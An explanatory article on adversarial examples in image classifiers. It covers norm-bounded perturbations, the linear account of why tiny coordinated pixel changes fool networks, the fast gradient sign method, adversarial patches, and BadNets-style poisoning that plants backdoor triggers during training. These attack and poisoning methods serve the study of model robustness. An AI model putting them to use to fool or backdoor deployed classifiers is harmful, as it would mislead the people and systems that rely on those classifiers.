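# Adversarial examples as coordinated sums of many tiny input changes, compared with patches and backdoor triggers

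## Small changes everywhere or one large signal: the two kinds of failure

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. Typically, a classifier labels a photograph correctly, someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and the classifier then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of this weakness in neural networks since 2013 but have not eliminated it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that human vision is still far more robust than any network, despite a decade of work on defences.

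A classifier can also fail because of something easy to see, such as a printed sticker next to the object or a mark that a dishonest trainer has taught the model to associate with a chosen label.

### From pixels to a decision

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, called coordinates. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has three brightness values (red, green and blue). The values here run from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). Image files usually store them in 8-bit steps, so the smallest change such a file can hold is 1/255, or about 0.004.

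The network is made of small units called neurons. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a unit that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple fixed function. One common choice of function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training means finding weights that give the right answers on labelled examples.

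The last layer produces one score per class, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

If a classifier gives an image logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and the predicted label is "cat". Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the label depends only on which logit is highest. To change the label to "dog", an attacker has to close the gap of 1 between the "cat" and "dog" logits.

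The input gradient shows how. During training, the software computes how fast the loss (a number that is high when the model gives the right label a low probability) changes as each weight changes. The same calculation works on the pixels: hold the weights fixed, and ask how fast the loss, or a logit, changes as each coordinate changes. The list of those rates is the input gradient. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for the job, gets all 150,528 of them in a single backward pass through the network. Write $g_i$ for the rate at coordinate $i$ and $\delta_i$ for the change someone makes there. For small changes, the total effect is then roughly

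$$g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$$

If the output changes at a rate of 2 with respect to an input coordinate, raising that coordinate by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the output. This approximation is less accurate for larger changes, because the rates change as the input does.

The sign of each rate gives the direction in which to push that coordinate. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses only these signs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as moving every pixel at once by the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. Random noise lacks this coordination, so its contributions mostly cancel.

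### Four measures of size

The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, written δ. Calling it small requires a measure, and the usual ones come from one formula:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting p to 1 gives the total absolute change, and setting it to 2 gives the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, only the largest single change matters, which is the L∞ size. L0 is a plain count of the coordinates that changed. (Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, even if all three of its values change.)

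Here are two ways to change an image of four grey pixels. Change A moves every pixel by 0.1, in the pattern (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1). Change B raises the third pixel by 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Measure | What it measures | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L1 | total absolute change | 0.4 | 0.4 |
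| L0 | number of changed coordinates | 4 | 1 |

Change B is larger under L∞ and L2, change A is larger under L0, and the two are equal under L1. Change A is a small-scale example of a spread-out perturbation, whose effect is the sum of small contributions from most coordinates. Change B is a localized perturbation, which stays within a small region or a few coordinates, where the changes may be large.

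The disagreement gets much worse at realistic sizes. The most common limit in tests on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, is an L∞ size of 8/255, or about 0.03. Suppose every coordinate of a 224 × 224 colour image changes by that much. The L2 size of the change is about 12, the same as turning a 7 × 7 pixel square from black to white. Its L1 size is the same as that of a square of roughly 40 × 40 pixels. A limit of 8/255 on the L∞ size allows the faint change and rules out both squares. A limit of 5,000 on the number of changed coordinates does the reverse. So the choice of measure largely determines which kind of failure counts as small, before anyone runs an experiment.

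It also assumes that a small enough change won't alter the class a human would give the image. The definition in Petersen and Zech has three conditions: the perturbation is below some size, the true class (the one a human would give) stays the same, and the classifier is right about the original but wrong about the altered version. In practice nobody asks a human about each altered image, so the second condition is dropped. The working definition in Salvatore and colleagues, which is the usual one, requires only a wrong label and a perturbation within the limit, which is used in place of human judgment.

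*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a principled reason for using L∞. A change smaller than one 8-bit step would vanish when a camera or a file rounds the values, so a sensible classifier should not respond to it. But that reason covers only changes below 1/255. For handwritten digits, the paper allows changes of 0.25 because those pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. This is a different standard, since it requires the digits to stay legible rather than the changes to be invisible. Neither justification fully covers the customary limit of 8/255.

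Behavioural evidence does not support any of the four measures. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports tests on people in which no value of p fitted human perception, and neither did several more elaborate measures of image similarity. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used these norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed a good match with perception without giving evidence, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no reason. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that the mismatch runs in both directions. A slight rotation is almost invisible but large by these measures, while erasing a few important edges can be a small change that alters what a person sees. A limit like 8/255 is best treated as a test condition that is easy to compute and to compare across papers.

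### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. Because this problem is very hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the change's squared size and a penalty for missing the target label. They adjusted the weighting until they found the smallest change that still worked.

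The adversarial changes were hardly perceptible, but they did far more damage than much larger random noise. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, including those with a different architecture and those trained on a different part of the data. Even plain linear classifiers were vulnerable.

An early guess was that adversarial images lie in rare pockets of input space. Ordinary test images almost never land in one, yet the pockets are dense, in the way that fractions are dense on the number line. A point picked at random from the line will almost surely not be a fraction, but there are fractions as close to it as you like.

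The idea of pockets fits the result with random noise, but it doesn't explain why the pockets exist. It also has trouble explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If pockets were accidents of one network's convoluted decision surface, a second network trained on different data ought to have different ones. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues dropped the idea for a much simpler explanation, in which many tiny changes add up even when the model is linear.

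Newer measurements also suggest that "pocket" is the wrong word. Salvatore and colleagues started from images of pure noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 or 20 for real photographs of one class. So the region that the network assigns to "cat" extends in nearly every direction, and they propose that any image therefore lies close to it. The region can still take up a tiny share of the volume, which would explain why noise misses it. Their toy calculation only partly supports the proposal. When the region is an ellipsoid, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rises.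 But a change of 8/255 to every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of only about 3, so the toy geometry leaves much of the closeness unexplained.

### Who controls what

An attacker who makes an imperceptible change to all pixels controls only the input and doesn't tamper with the model's training. The attacker usually tailors the perturbation to one image. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image network, give wrong labels by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Computing the gradient used to find the perturbation requires the network's weights, but an attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting perturbation on the original network.

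*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) drops the requirement that the change be invisible. An adversarial patch replaces a small region of the image with a pattern optimised to control the network's output. The attacker needs to control only part of the input, again does not interfere with training, and need not know what the rest of the picture will contain, because the optimisation runs over many photographs, positions and angles. In the paper's demonstration, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a banana with 97% confidence, and placing a printed sticker on the table changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A person still sees a banana and can see the sticker too, but Brown and colleagues note that this visibility may not matter much to an attacker, since many systems run without anyone checking each input.

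To use a backdoor trigger, an attacker must interfere with the model's training and later control a small part of its input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, consider a user who pays an outside firm to train a model or downloads one ready-made. The attacker adds examples to the training data that carry a chosen mark and a false label. The finished model does well on the user's own tests, which don't contain the mark, but gives the output the attacker chose whenever the mark appears. One of their marks was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The attacker can pick almost any pattern as a trigger and train the model to respond to it, whereas someone making a patch has to search for a pattern that already affects a network nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues therefore describe ordinary adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models" and distinguish them from backdoors.

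The official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST makes the same division. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by, among other things, the stage of the model's life at which they happen and the attacker's access, and it lists evasion (altering the inputs of a finished model) separately from backdoor poisoning. By that standard, a patch belongs with the imperceptible change because both leave the training alone, even though a patch looks more like a backdoor trigger such as the Post-it note.

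Appearance is not a very reliable way to tell these attacks apart, though. Brown and colleagues disguised some of their patches as tie-dye. The mark in the original BadNets attack altered a few pixels, but a later attack, WaNet, uses triggers that people cannot perceive, as *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) explains. A pattern becomes a trigger when someone tampers with the model's training, and it can be faint and cover the whole image.

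### Many contributions or one

In each of these cases, a wrong logit has to exceed the right one, either through many small contributions or through one large one.

For pixels, the distinction between many small changes and one large signal is less clear than the definitions suggest. A patch covering 5% of a 224 × 224 image contains more than 7,500 coordinates. No single coordinate causes the failure on its own, and the optimisation that produces the patch adjusts them all together, much as an attack on the whole image does. Calling the patch "one signal" makes sense only if something inside the network responds to it as a unit.

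That something would be an internal feature, a pattern the network computes from the pixels in its middle layers, such as an edge, a texture or perhaps "toaster". A feature need not belong to a single neuron. In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues also found that individual neurons in the upper layers were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them, which suggests looking for features in directions that run across many neurons.

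A perturbation can be spread out in the input but concentrated in the model's internal features, or the reverse. A change that is faint in every pixel might add up, within a few layers, to one feature at full strength, which would then reach the logits as a single large signal. Or it might change thousands of features slightly and stay spread out all the way to the logits. A sticker could likewise drive one feature very hard or activate many. Measuring δ in pixels cannot distinguish these cases, because all four measures of size apply only to the input.

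## How tiny changes add up in a linear classifier

Linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, and in their case one can work out exactly how the tiny changes add up. A linear classifier has no hidden layers. It computes a single weighted sum of the n input coordinates, plus a bias b, and chooses between two classes by the sign of this score:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

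With more than two classes, each class has its own list of weights. The gap between two logits has the same linear form, with w as the difference between the two lists. The input gradient of the score is w for every image. Multiplying each input change by its weight in w and adding the results therefore gives the exact change in the score, even for large changes. For a deep network, the same calculation with the gradient is only an approximation.

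### From the weights to the best perturbation

Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_n\delta_n$$

Suppose no coordinate may change by more than ε. Each term involves only one coordinate, so an attacker who wants to raise the score can maximise the terms one at a time. The most that $w_i\delta_i$ can reach is $\varepsilon|w_i|$, which takes a full step of ε, upward if the weight is positive and downward if it is negative. Doing this everywhere gives δ = ε sign(w), and the score rises by

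$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n$$

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

For four pixels with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and a limit of 0.1, the best perturbation is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which is change A from the earlier example. It raises the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. The formula gives the same answer with ε = 0.1, m = 2 and n = 4.

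The derivation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who drew attention to the factor n, the number of coordinates. As n increases, the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε, but the shift in the score grows if the average weight doesn't shrink. With enough coordinates, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

### Aligned signs and random signs

The sum is large only because every term has the same sign. If the attacker moves each coordinate up or down by ε at random, each term is equally likely to help or hurt the attack, and the total averages zero. Its typical size is the square root of the sum of the squared terms, which equals ε times the L2 length of w. For the four pixels above, that is 0.1 × √18, or about 0.42. This is roughly half of what the aligned change achieves, a fairly large share because there are so few pixels.

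With a realistic number of pixels they do very badly. Take a 224 × 224 colour image, so n = 150,528, and draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The L2 length of w is then about 1, and the average size of a weight is about 0.00206. Set ε to 8/255. By simple arithmetic, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.00206 \times 150{,}528 \approx 9.7$$

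and the random one typically shifts it by 8/255 × 1, or about 0.03. Both change every coordinate by the same amount and would look equally faint, but the effect of one is about 310 times that of the other. The ratio depends on the L1 length of w, which is large for nearly all weight vectors in high dimensions. Petersen and Zech state this as a limit: if w comes at random from the ball of vectors with L2 length at most 1, the chance that its L1 length exceeds any fixed number tends to 1 as the dimension grows.

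A shift of 9.7 means little without knowing how large the scores are to begin with. In this example, the photograph's own contribution to the score, w·x, has a typical size equal to the root-mean-square brightness of its coordinates. That is about 0.5 for an ordinary picture. Measured by L2 length, the photograph is about 16 times as large as the perturbation, yet the perturbation moves the score about 20 times as much. (Trained weights are not random, and training makes them respond to real images more than these do.)

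Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, such as a photograph. A linear score depends only on the part of the input that lines up with the weights, so a faint pattern that matches them closely can affect the score more than a much stronger one that doesn't. The effect is accidental because nobody designed the weights to respond to a hidden pattern. They were trained for another purpose, but any list of weights has a pattern to which it responds most strongly.

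Random signs tend to cancel, which also explains why adding noise to the training images is a poor defence. Such noise has an expected effect of zero on a linear score, so it often makes the images hardly any harder to classify. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network with random changes of ±ε in every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of the aligned examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

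### How the size limit shapes the attack

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε gains nothing by leaving any pixel unchanged. Under a different limit, the best attack on the same weights is different. Change A satisfies every limit in the table below but is the best choice under only one of them.

| Limit | Best change for weights (2, −1, 3, −2) | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ at most 0.1 | (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.8 |
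| L2 at most 0.2 | (+0.09, −0.05, +0.14, −0.09) | 0.85 |
| L1 at most 0.4 | (0, 0, +0.4, 0) | 1.2 |

Under an L2 limit, the perturbation should point in the same direction as w, so each coordinate changes in proportion to its weight. Under an L1 limit, the total amount of change is fixed, and the attacker should put all of it into the coordinate with the largest weight, where each unit of change has the most effect. This is the single large change from the earlier example, change B.

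Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give a formula that covers all these cases. To bring the score exactly to zero with the smallest possible $L_p$ size, set q = p/(p − 1) and change each coordinate by

$$\delta_i = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_q^q}\,|w_i|^{\,q-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$$

The exponent q − 1 determines how strongly the attack concentrates on coordinates with large weights. For the L∞ limit the exponent is 0, and every coordinate changes by the same amount. For L2 it is 1, and the changes are proportional to w. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without bound, and nearly all of the change goes to the coordinate with the largest weight. How concentrated an attack on a linear model is therefore depends on the chosen limit as well as the weights.

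In a real image, an attacker usually can't use the pure L1 solution, because a pixel can't go beyond fully on or off. With the random weights above, taking the most heavily weighted coordinate of a mid-grey image to its extreme moves the score by only about 0.006. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) therefore moves the most heavily weighted coordinate as far as its range allows, then the next most heavily weighted, and so on, stopping when the score crosses the boundary. By calculation, shifting the score by 0.5 in this way on the random weights would take about 100 coordinates, and shifting it by 9.7 would take about 2,800, just under 2% of the total. Spread over all coordinates, a shift of 0.5 takes a change of only 0.0016 in each, less than half of an 8-bit step. Even a concentrated attack on these weights is therefore a sum of many contributions, though they are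 far fewer and larger than when the change is spread over every coordinate.

The pixel range matters in trained networks too. Modas and colleagues ran the unrestricted L1 attack on VGG-16, a standard image network. It succeeded almost every time while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 in a 224 × 224 image. When they cut the altered values back to the legal range, the success rate fell to 13%. Attacks under L2 and L∞ limits change almost every pixel slightly, so few values leave the legal range and cutting those back makes little difference.

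### Threes and sevens

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 grey pixels. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, to tell 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the digits wrong. They then changed every pixel's value by 0.25, using the signs of the weights to push each digit towards the wrong class, and the classifier got 99% wrong.

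For a linear score, no other change within the limit does more damage. A digit's margin is its score, counted as positive when it favours the right class. The attack subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, from every digit's margin, so a correctly classified digit becomes misclassified exactly when its margin was smaller than that. An error rate of 99% means that nearly all the digits had margins below 0.25‖w‖₁. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten would make both the shift and the margins ten times as large, so the same digits would be misclassified.

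The attack adds the same perturbation to every 3 and its negative to every 7. Goodfellow and colleagues show this perturbation in the paper and remark that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

The experiment is weaker evidence about invisible changes than its numbers make it seem, because the images have only 784 coordinates and changes of 0.25 are easy to see. The perturbation is also large in L2 length, at 0.25 × 28 = 7. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, discuss a lecture in which Goodfellow pointed out that a natural 3 and a natural 7 can lie within 3.96 of each other. So this perturbation is longer than a change that would turn one digit into the other. People can still read the digit because the perturbation forms a pattern that has little to do with how they recognise digits.

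### When a shifted score is a mistake

A large shift in the score produces an adversarial example only if the correct answer stays the same. Petersen and Zech work out when this happens if the correct answer also follows a linear rule, with its own weights. Suppose we push a correctly labeled image along w until it just crosses the classifier's boundary. The result is an adversarial example if the image's distance to the true boundary is greater than the length of the push times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and the true weights. If the classifier has learned exactly the true weights, any change that crosses its boundary also crosses the true one, so there are no adversarial examples, however many pixels the image has.

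The many small terms are therefore dangerous only when the classifier's weights differ from the true ones, which can happen even when accuracy is good. Petersen and Zech give an example in which all real images lie along a single line through input space. A classifier whose weights are almost at right angles to that line can label every real image correctly, but a very short step off the line is enough to change the label.

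Fawzi and colleagues explain why accurate linear classifiers often have small margins. They prove that if a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, the average L2 distance from an image to its boundary is at most half the distance between the two classes' average images. This is because the average margin depends only on where those two averages fall along w. Photographs of aeroplanes vary so much that their average is a blur, and so is the average photograph of a car. These two blurs are close together, and the boundary of every accurate linear classifier has to pass between them.

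A toy problem shows how tiny changes add up. Images in one class contain a bright vertical line, and images in the other contain a bright horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical class and slightly darker in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can't use the direction of the line, because the two classes' average images are the same apart from the faint brightness difference. But it can reach perfect accuracy by adding up all the pixels. If the images are 50 × 50 and the brightness difference is 0.002 either way, changing every pixel by 0.002 is enough to bring an image to the decision boundary. The classifier's decision depends entirely on thousands of faint contributions, not on the line that a person would look at.

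A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels together, can detect the direction of the line. In the 2 × 2 version of the problem, Fawzi and colleagues calculate that fooling it takes a change of L2 length 0.71, against 0.1 for the best linear classifier. They conclude that classifiers are easy to fool when they are not flexible enough for the task. Their measurements, on images scaled to a length of 1, support this for digits, where switching from a linear to a more flexible classifier raised the average change needed to fool it from 0.08 to as much as 0.32. For photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the average rose only from 0.04 to 0.06, so flexibility alone did not help much there.

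### How much longer random noise has to be

The comparison between aligned and random signs extends to noise in any direction. The shortest change that flips a linear classifier's answer goes straight to the boundary, along w. If the input has d coordinates, a random direction is nearly at right angles to w, and typically only about 1/√d of its length is movement towards the boundary. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change to reach the boundary.

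Fawzi and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ be the L2 length of the smallest change that flips the label, averaged over images. Let $\rho_{\text{rand}}$ be the greatest length at which noise in a random direction flips the label with a probability of at most τ, again averaged over images. For any linear classifier, and any τ below 1/12,

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\tau)}}\,\rho_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \rho_{\text{rand}} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1-12\tau}}\,\rho_{\text{adv}}$$

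If τ is 1%, the noise can be between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times as long as the smallest adversarial change. The distance the noise moves the input towards the boundary is nearly normally distributed, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the ratio should be roughly √d/2.33, or 0.43√d.

They also measured both lengths, using τ = 1% and a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to keep its boundary away from the data. The last column of the table shows the rough calculation.

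| Task | Smallest adversarial change | Random noise | Measured ratio | √d/2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 5 (d = 784) | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| Aeroplanes and cars (d = 3,072) | 0.04 | 0.94 | 23.5 | 24 |

The agreement is close. Since every image has a length of 1, the classifier tolerates noise nearly as large as the image itself, but an aligned change of 4% to 8% of that length defeats it. Stability under random noise is thus no evidence of stability under attack. (A random perturbation could in principle hit on the aligned pattern, but with this many coordinates that would be an extraordinarily rare event.)

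### Attacks within a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study cases between random noise and an attacker who controls every direction. Their attacker can use only m randomly chosen directions, but can pick the best combination of them. (Here m is a number of directions, not the average weight.) For a linear classifier, they prove that the smallest successful change is about √(d/m) times as long as it would be for an unrestricted attacker. This is because m random directions capture about m/d of the squared length of w, and the attacker can use only that part. The factor falls from √d at m = 1, which is random noise, to 1 at m = d, where the attacker is unrestricted. For very small m, the actual ratio varies widely around this factor.

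Because of the square root, an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the directions needs a change only 10 times as long as the smallest possible one, which may still be too faint to notice. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes in a photograph. They used one such pattern for every 228 coordinates, so in theory the change needed was about 15 times the minimum. The best combination made the network classify the photograph as "pineapple", although it looked the same as the original.

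They tested the formula on four deep networks, averaging over 1,000 images for each. Two were small LeNet networks, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10, and two were larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet photographs. With a quarter of the directions available, the predicted ratio is 2, and the measured averages were between 2.00 and 2.02. With 1% available, the predicted ratio is 10, and the averages were 10.5 and 11.0 for the two LeNets and 10.4 for both VGG networks. Individual tests varied more in the small networks, with a standard deviation of 3.4 for the MNIST LeNet and 0.6 for VGG-F. The smallest fraction they measured was 1%, which is still about 1,500 directions for a large photograph. For purely random noise, the only evidence from these networks is one picture of a cauliflower, in which noise strong enough to change the label is plainly visible.

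For a network that isn't linear, the theorem requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure its curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it, taken at the point where the fit is tightest. A large ball means a flat boundary. The curvature κ is one divided by that ball's radius, and if r is the distance from the image to the boundary, the condition is roughly

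$$\kappa\, r \le 0.2\,\frac{m}{d}$$

When m is 1% of d, the radius has to be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. With fewer directions available, the attacker needs a larger change to succeed, so the boundary has to stay flat over a longer distance. When the condition holds for all the nearby classes, the ratio is between roughly 0.9 and 1.45 times √(d/m).

Nobody knows whether real networks meet this condition, because κ is very hard to compute in so many dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary around randomly chosen images. In these slices, the boundary looked nearly straight except where the regions of several classes meet. In one network, the curvature seen in the slices would satisfy the condition even if m were a thousandth of d. But a slice can miss bending in other directions. The good match between the formula and the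 measurements doesn't prove that the condition holds either, because the formula can be accurate even when the condition fails.

A flat boundary also does not imply a linear score. Passing a linear score through a steep S-shaped curve leaves the boundary flat and in the same place, but equal steps towards it no longer change the score by equal amounts. The tests therefore support the linear picture for the distances at which labels change, but they do not establish that the effects of small changes along the way simply add up in a deep network's score.

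## Does the linear account hold for deep networks?

In a deep network, the sum over pixels is only an approximation, and it may not stay accurate over the distance an attack covers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that it stays accurate enough to explain why deep networks are easy to fool, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which make them easy to train. A ReLU neuron is linear on either side of zero. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest, so it is linear as long as the same sum stays largest. Even neurons with S-shaped response curves train best on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

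### One step along the gradient

If a network is nearly linear around an image, the best attack on a linear classifier should also work on the network, with the input gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this. It sets

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

where J is the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on several models. The last column of the table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its wrong answers.

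| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

(The CIFAR-10 pixels had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so a change of 0.1 is a fifth of their normal spread.)

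The radial basis function (RBF) network, included for contrast, gives a class a high probability only near a stored template, and its confidence falls in every direction away from that template. FGSM still made the network misclassify more than half the digits, but its confidence in those wrong answers was very low, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the weights, which helps explain why the other models had such high confidence in their mistakes.

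Lowering a network's confidence does not necessarily reduce its errors, though. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained digit classifiers with increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Under FGSM, the networks with smaller weights were less confident, but their accuracy followed no consistent pattern. This makes sense, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor lowers the winning class's probability without changing which class wins. The experiment therefore tested the effect of weight size more than that of linearity.

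Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted all ten logits for one handwritten 4 while varying ε along the attack direction. The curves were made up of nearly straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Although it comes from only one image, this result is hard to reconcile with the early idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, which the attack would enter and then leave.

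The training experiments in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" fit the idea that the attack depends on coordinating the signs of many small changes. Training a maxout network with random changes of ±ε hardly helped, and training with changes drawn uniformly from the range between −ε and ε left its error on FGSM examples at 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples instead reduced that error to 17.9%.

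The linear account may also explain why the same altered image fools different networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all networks trained on a task resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to a linear softmax classifier. The linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time. Counting only the digits that both networks got wrong, the two agreed 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the maxout network. Averaging many networks did not help much. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still got 87.9% of adversarial digits wrong when the attack used the gradient of only one of them.

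This is decent evidence that the networks are vulnerable to input changes in the same direction. But linear classifiers do fairly well on handwritten digits, so we would expect a network trained on digits to resemble one. The resemblance could be much weaker for networks trained on photographs, where linear classifiers do badly.

### Bigger images, bigger scores

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the argument that images become easier to attack as the number of coordinates, n, grows. The shift an attacker can cause in the score grows with n, but the original score w·x is also a sum of n terms. If the typical sizes of the weights and pixels stay the same, both grow in proportion to n, so the shift stays the same size relative to the score and a larger image is no easier to attack.

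They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, filling in the new pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise. A linear support vector machine got 2.7% of the digits wrong at either size. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took a change with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel of 0.164 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, so having 51 times as many pixels hardly reduced the change each one needed.

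The disagreement is about whether the terms of w·x mostly have the same sign. In the earlier example with random weights they don't, so the photograph's terms mostly cancel and their sum grows only like √n, while the sum of the attacker's terms grows like n. Trained weights respond to real differences between the classes, so many of the image's terms have the same sign, as the attacker's do. Enlarging a digit by interpolation, which repeats the same evidence over more pixels, is the case most favourable to Tanay and Griffin's argument, but it does show that dimension alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is.

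They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier had weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach the classifier's boundary, an attacker has to change all 5,000 pixels on the right by about 0.5, which turns the black half grey. A person would also call that image halfway between the classes, so although thousands of contributions still add up, an attack that changes the classifier's answer also changes the correct one.

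Tanay and Griffin also dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that a person would not connect the perturbation with the difference between a 3 and a 7. They think a person would, because the weights look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, and the changes are easy to see. By contrast, the perturbations that fool a deep network on photographs are invisible and look like fine-grained noise, so even a complete explanation of the digit result might not carry over to photographs.

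### Tilting the boundary

Their alternative starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of input space. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but the boundary also extends outside it, where the training images barely constrain its position. The boundary can therefore lie at a shallow angle to the data and pass very close to all of it.

For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin turn this into a calculation. Take as a baseline the classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image. Its weights point straight from one average to the other. Let D be the distance between the two averages, and let θ be the angle between these weights and those of some other classifier whose boundary also passes through the midpoint. The distance from either average to that boundary is

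$$\tfrac{D}{2}\cos\theta$$

At θ = 0, this distance is half that between the averages, which is the upper limit Fawzi and colleagues proved for accurate linear classifiers. It shrinks to zero as θ approaches a right angle.

Such a large tilt need not reduce accuracy. Tilting the weights towards a direction in which the images vary very little changes very few labels, and it changes none if the images don't vary in that direction. Suppose the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the images. By the cosine rule, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the data.

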